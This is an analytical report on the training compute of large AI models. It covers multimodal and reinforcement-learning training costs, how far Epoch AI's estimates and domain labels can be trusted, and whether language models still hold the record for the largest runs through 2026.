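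Adding images to an existing language model takes much less compute than training a second giant model. Nvidia's NVLM-D 72B, for example, is based on Alibaba's language model Qwen2-72B, and Epoch AI lists both at 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The extra training on images was apparently too small to change the rounded total. The combined model also lets users ask questions about a picture and get answers in words, which a vision model alone can't do.

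A developer can instead train one model on text and images from the start. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models to measure how much compute this takes. Some had a vision encoder, while others took in patches of the image almost directly. The two designs reached about the same loss with the same compute, but the models without an encoder trained faster and used less memory.

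Loss, averaged over captions, documents with pictures, and plain text, fell in proportion to C^−0.049, where C is training compute. The exponent for GPT-3 was −0.048, so adding images didn't noticeably worsen the return on extra compute. The multimodal exponent was −0.061 for captions but −0.042 for plain text, which made up only 10% of the training mixture. The multimodal models were small, with at most about 4 billion active parameters.

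*More Than Seeing* (2026) tested whether training on visual content makes models worse at language. Models trained with and without it predicted plain text almost equally well, and the benefit of visual training for tasks involving images grew with compute. These models had at most 3 billion active parameters, so the results may not hold at the frontier.

Joint training still involves compromises. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that images and text complemented each other but that vision needed significantly more data. A mixture-of-experts design helped by providing the large capacity that language needs while handling the extra data that vision needs. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* found that the best balance between model size and data follows different trends for language and multimodal tasks, so a single model can't be ideal for both.

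### The return of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the training method behind AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, has since become a large part of language-model training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a pretrained model writes 16 answers to each maths problem. Training scores the answers and makes the better ones more likely. As with self-play in Go, much of the computation goes into producing the data.

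Developers publish few figures for reinforcement learning's share of training compute. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from January 2025, Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. That percentage appears to compare chip time. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, against 15% to 35% in pretraining, so the share of FLOP was probably lower. Yet Epoch AI's totals for the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, and for V3, the model it was built on, imply that about 15% of R1's compute came after V3. R1's additional training stages may explain part of the gap, but these estimates are also rough.

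The share then rose quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the same increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI wrote in *Grok 4* (2025) that it ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, but it did not give an exact share.

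Epoch AI's list puts Grok 3's total training compute at 70% of Grok 4's. If Grok 4 reused Grok 3's pretraining, at least 30% of its compute went to later training. If "pretraining scale" means as much compute as pretraining used, later training's share would be about half. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate partly on assumptions about how much training had grown since Grok 3, so the 30% isn't independent evidence.

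Reports from 2026 support the same conclusion less directly. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote that OpenAI had used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that major gains came from reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reported that Scale AI, which supplies training data to large developers, now worked mostly on reinforcement learning. The highest share of compute for reinforcement learning comes from a second-hand source, *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied. It reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model.

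Returns from reinforcement learning are harder to predict than those from pretraining. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, then approaches a ceiling. Using the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, they accurately predicted the second half. The ceiling depended on technical choices. For example, higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% of problems solved. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted its data well. Extrapolating to about twice the compute was reliable in maths, but less so in coding and planning. Epoch AI also cautions that there is little public data on the subject.

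Developers thus increased spending on reinforcement learning more than tenfold before anyone had published a scaling law for it as dependable as the one for pretraining. Predictable returns may have helped language models in 2020, but they evidently aren't necessary for a large investment. Reinforcement learning still required data that was expensive to generate, as it had in games, but it now improved a general-purpose model that already had paying users. This supports the explanation based on breadth of use. Pretraining may matter just as much, though, because a model that has already learned from text can solve some problems when reinforcement learning begins, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to start from random play.

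## How far can the finding be trusted?

The rankings cover only training runs whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, and 62% of the models in its database have no compute figure. If the missing runs come mostly from other fields, language's lead could be partly due to differences in what developers publish.

### Undisclosed runs

The confirmed list may underrepresent image, video and robotics systems. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 confirmed large-scale models and, separately, 86 possible ones, which included a higher proportion of these systems. They noted that companies such as Runway, which sells a video generator, typically don't disclose their training data or hardware, and that robotics teams often have to collect their own private data.

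Language models would very probably still be the majority if the unconfirmed models were included. Of the 81 confirmed models, 74 handled language, including 5 that also handled vision. If all 86 unconfirmed models exceeded 10^23 FLOP, at least 77 of them would have to be non-language models for language models to make up less than half of the combined total. Rahman and colleagues describe the mix of domains in the two groups as broadly similar.

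The selection rule may have missed some candidates. It excluded models with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points, cut-offs based on the confirmed models, most of which were language models. Game-playing systems can use a lot of compute to train a small network, so the rule might have excluded one with a large undisclosed training run.

A few undisclosed runs could still change the top ten. In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found 33. Thirty were language models, many of them multimodal, and three were video generators: OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models above that threshold. Epoch AI thought two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance, were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out that they exceeded it.

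Epoch AI gives no figure for the training compute of Sora or Veo. It placed them above 10^25 FLOP because they outperformed Meta's Movie Gen and their developers had more computing power available. That reasoning depends on Movie Gen's training compute, which Epoch AI put slightly under 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI's list of notable models puts Movie Gen Video at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the threshold. If the lower figure is right, Sora and Veo could have used several times as much compute as Movie Gen and still have fallen below 10^25 FLOP.

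On that lower figure, Movie Gen Video is still the largest run on the list that clearly didn't produce a language model. Grok 4 used about 310 times as much compute, but it came out nine months later. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is a fairer comparison because it was the largest known run when Movie Gen appeared in October 2024. It used 31 times as much compute as Movie Gen Video.

A video model with undisclosed compute could enter the 2025 top ten with far less compute than Grok 4. Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5 is tenth at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so Veo 3 would rank eighth or higher if it really used more than 10^25 FLOP. But the list also lacks many language models. Adding the ones from Epoch AI's search, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, brings the number of 2025 language models above 10^25 FLOP to 13, even without GPT-5. To make the top ten, Veo 3 would then need to have used more compute than at least four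 of them.

The list is also more likely to miss video generators, because Epoch AI's test-score method doesn't work for them. At least four of the ten largest runs of 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) have estimates from this method, while Sora and Veo 2 have no estimates and so can't appear. Epoch AI's search methods also favor language models, since it looked for little-known developers on language benchmarks and chatbot leaderboards but had to check video services one by one.

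Of the list's 22 models from 2025, only one doesn't handle language. It is FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model that used 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Because the list includes so few non-language models, the absence of video models from the 2025 top ten is weak evidence that video runs were small.

Nvidia's Cosmos models, which generate video for training robots and self-driving cars, show how large a missing run might be. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia trained them on 20 million hours of video, or about 9 quadrillion tokens. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, training even a one-billion-parameter model on that data once would take 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. However, the token count may describe the footage Nvidia collected rather than what any one model processed. Epoch AI's search covered Nvidia and didn't put Cosmos among the 33.

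It is therefore safer to say that nearly all of the largest runs in 2024 and 2025 involved language, rather than ten out of ten as the rankings show.

### Errors in the estimates

Epoch AI's confidence grades allow for errors of a factor of 3, 10 or about 31. For any two runs, the table below gives a rough chance that the run listed as smaller was actually the larger, assuming that both estimates have the same grade and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

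| Larger and smaller run | Listed gap | Both Confident | Both Likely | Both Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and AlphaStar | 2.8-fold | 14% | 30% | 36% |
| PaLM and Parti | 4.9-fold | 5% | 21% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Movie Gen Video | 31-fold | under 0.1% | 4% | 12% |
| Grok 4 and Movie Gen Video | 310-fold | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |

We can therefore be much more confident that language leads than about when it took the lead. Putting Movie Gen at 10^25 FLOP would raise the last row to about 2% if both estimates are Likely and 9% if both are Speculative, so Grok 4 would still be much more likely to be the larger training run.

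These percentages don't allow for bias. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are right on average. An error confined to one domain would change the order, though one that affected every model equally wouldn't. The AlphaGo revision, which cut the estimates for two game-playing systems by factors of at least 150, was far larger than any of the grades allow for.

The estimates for two Google models, FLAN 137B and LaMDA, also seem inconsistent. FLAN is LaMDA's base model with some extra training on following instructions, so the two should have similar training compute. But Epoch AI lists FLAN at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP and LaMDA at 3.6 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. Both have 137 billion parameters, so by the six-FLOP rule FLAN would have trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens and LaMDA on about 440 billion. One estimate may count the whole dataset and the other only the text the model processed.

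If the lower figure is right for both, FLAN used slightly less compute than Jurassic-1-Jumbo and never held the record. Megatron-Turing NLG would then take the record in October 2021, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan would take it that December. Both are language models, so language would still be the leading field. But its lead over AlphaStar in September 2021 would shrink from 18-fold to about threefold, which is within the range of ordinary error. Language would not have a comfortable lead until ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which used nine times AlphaStar's compute, or PaLM in April 2022, which used 23 times.

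Recent estimates are unstable too. Epoch AI's mid-2025 search put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while its list of notable models gives 2.1 × 10^26, more than three times as much. The search put Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, while the list gives 3.5 × 10^26. These discrepancies matter when comparing OpenAI with xAI, but they don't affect a comparison between language and other fields.

### What the labels leave out

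"Multimodal" describes the kinds of data a model handles, but not how much of its training used each. The term ordinarily covers both NVLM-D, which had a small amount of image training, and the models of Shukor and colleagues, whose training data was only 10% plain text.

The data support the claim that the largest runs produce models that handle language, but they can't show that most of the computation in those runs went on text. This limitation matters more now than in 2023, because the five multimodal models in the 2025 top ten account for about 97% of its combined compute.

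Epoch AI also applies its labels unevenly. NVLM-D is labelled "vision" and "language" but not "multimodal". LLaVA-OV-72B, which answers questions about images, is labelled "multimodal" and "vision" but not "language", although it builds on the language model Qwen2-72B. Its total training compute is the same as Qwen2-72B's, 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts it first among models without the language label, ahead of Movie Gen Video.

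Multiple labels cause a different problem when people add up the domains. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI models by domain* (2025) uses Epoch AI's labels and counts a model once under each of them. Grok 4 has four labels, so it adds one to the totals for language, multimodal, vision and speech. The ten largest models of 2025 have 21 labels in total, of which 10 are "language". Dividing 10 by 21 would suggest that language models made up 48% of the group, although all ten models handle language. The right denominator is the separate series for all large-scale systems.

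Robotics totals need particular care because the compute listed for a robot-control model built on a language model includes the compute used to train that language model. OpenVLA, a 2024 model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, is listed at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and labelled as robotics, vision and language. It builds on Llama 2-7B, whose training took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about three-quarters of the total. Without that compute, OpenVLA would fall well short of the large-scale threshold. A rise in large-scale robotics models can therefore partly reflect earlier language-model training.

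The European Commission's rule of thumb treats a model as general-purpose if it meets the 10^23 FLOP threshold and can generate language, images or video. AlphaStar is large enough but generates none of these, and the same seems true of ESM3, a 2024 protein model that used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Movie Gen Video and the image generator DALL·E 2 meet both conditions. The category excludes narrow systems of any size but is broader than "language model", so a count of general-purpose models can't be used as a count of language models.

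### Training runs since late 2025

The list behind the rankings ends with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released on 5 September 2025. It has no entry for GPT-5, which came out the month before and broke the pattern of each GPT model using more training compute than the last.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new methods for training reasoning models, developed around September 2024, that made extra post-training worthwhile. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the training that follows it. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the new methods could deliver the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million and still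 spend $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the computing power for the necessary experiments, and enough suitable training data. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

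The largest training run thus no longer reliably produced the best model. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. A video developer could match the compute used for a typical leading language model long before it matched that of the largest run.

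Epoch AI also notes that when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. Self-play in Go raises the same difficulty. Counting the larger model's training could considerably raise the total for a recent language model, but the added compute would usually come from another language model.

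Much less information is available about 2026. An undated summary of Epoch AI's research, which links to polling data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November, gives a growth rate of fivefold a year for the top five language models but doesn't name the largest.

A higher figure appeared in a *New York Times* graphic by Aatish Bhatia on 15 October 2026. According to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), the graphic draws on Epoch AI's estimates and gives almost 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, over 50 million times as much as GPT-1. Parekh also traces the numbers to Epoch AI and reports 18 quintillion operations for GPT-1, which matches the 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in Epoch AI's own list. Fifty million times that is 9 × 10^26 FLOP, so the figures are consistent, but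 they don't show how Astra's compute was estimated or how large the error might be.

OpenAI's and Nvidia's statements about the hardware make the figure plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling this the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were from its Grace Blackwell generation. Each can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need nearly four months to reach 10^27 FLOP, or about two months at 8-bit precision. Neither executive said how long the run lasted, so this calculation only checks that the figure is feasible and is not a second estimate.

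At almost 10^27 FLOP, Astra would have used about twice as much compute as Grok 4, but fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have reached nearly 4 × 10^27 by mid-October 2026. Either the record has grown more slowly than the trend or someone has completed a larger run without publishing its size. Slower growth would fit the forecast that Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, gave in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in autumn 2025. He expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, because it would tie up too many of a developer's chips. Astra doesn't necessarily contradict him, since its total may include a lot of reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

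Estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos are weaker still. One, in *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, is based on the computing power a large AI company had in late 2025. It assumes that 300 megawatts of that capacity, enough for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, was used for one three-month run at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic could have trained Mythos on that much compute but may not have done so. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same figure for what is "probably Mythos 5", but it may rest on the same assumptions. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos's test results, reports finding no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

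In its mid-2025 search, Epoch AI made a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for training the earlier Claude Opus 4. It judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 10^25 FLOP but gave no specific estimate. More recent work covers companies more than models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but a company's total spending doesn't reveal the size of any single training run.

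If the Astra figure is right, a language model still holds the record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a system that writes software, browses the web and operates a computer. To match it, a video developer starting from Movie Gen's listed compute in October 2024 would have had to increase compute about 25-fold a year for two years. A developer starting from just under 10^25 FLOP would have needed about a tenfold increase a year, still twice as fast as the frontier has grown. An undisclosed video run of that size is therefore unlikely, but not impossible, because Sora or Veo may have started with more compute than Movie Gen.
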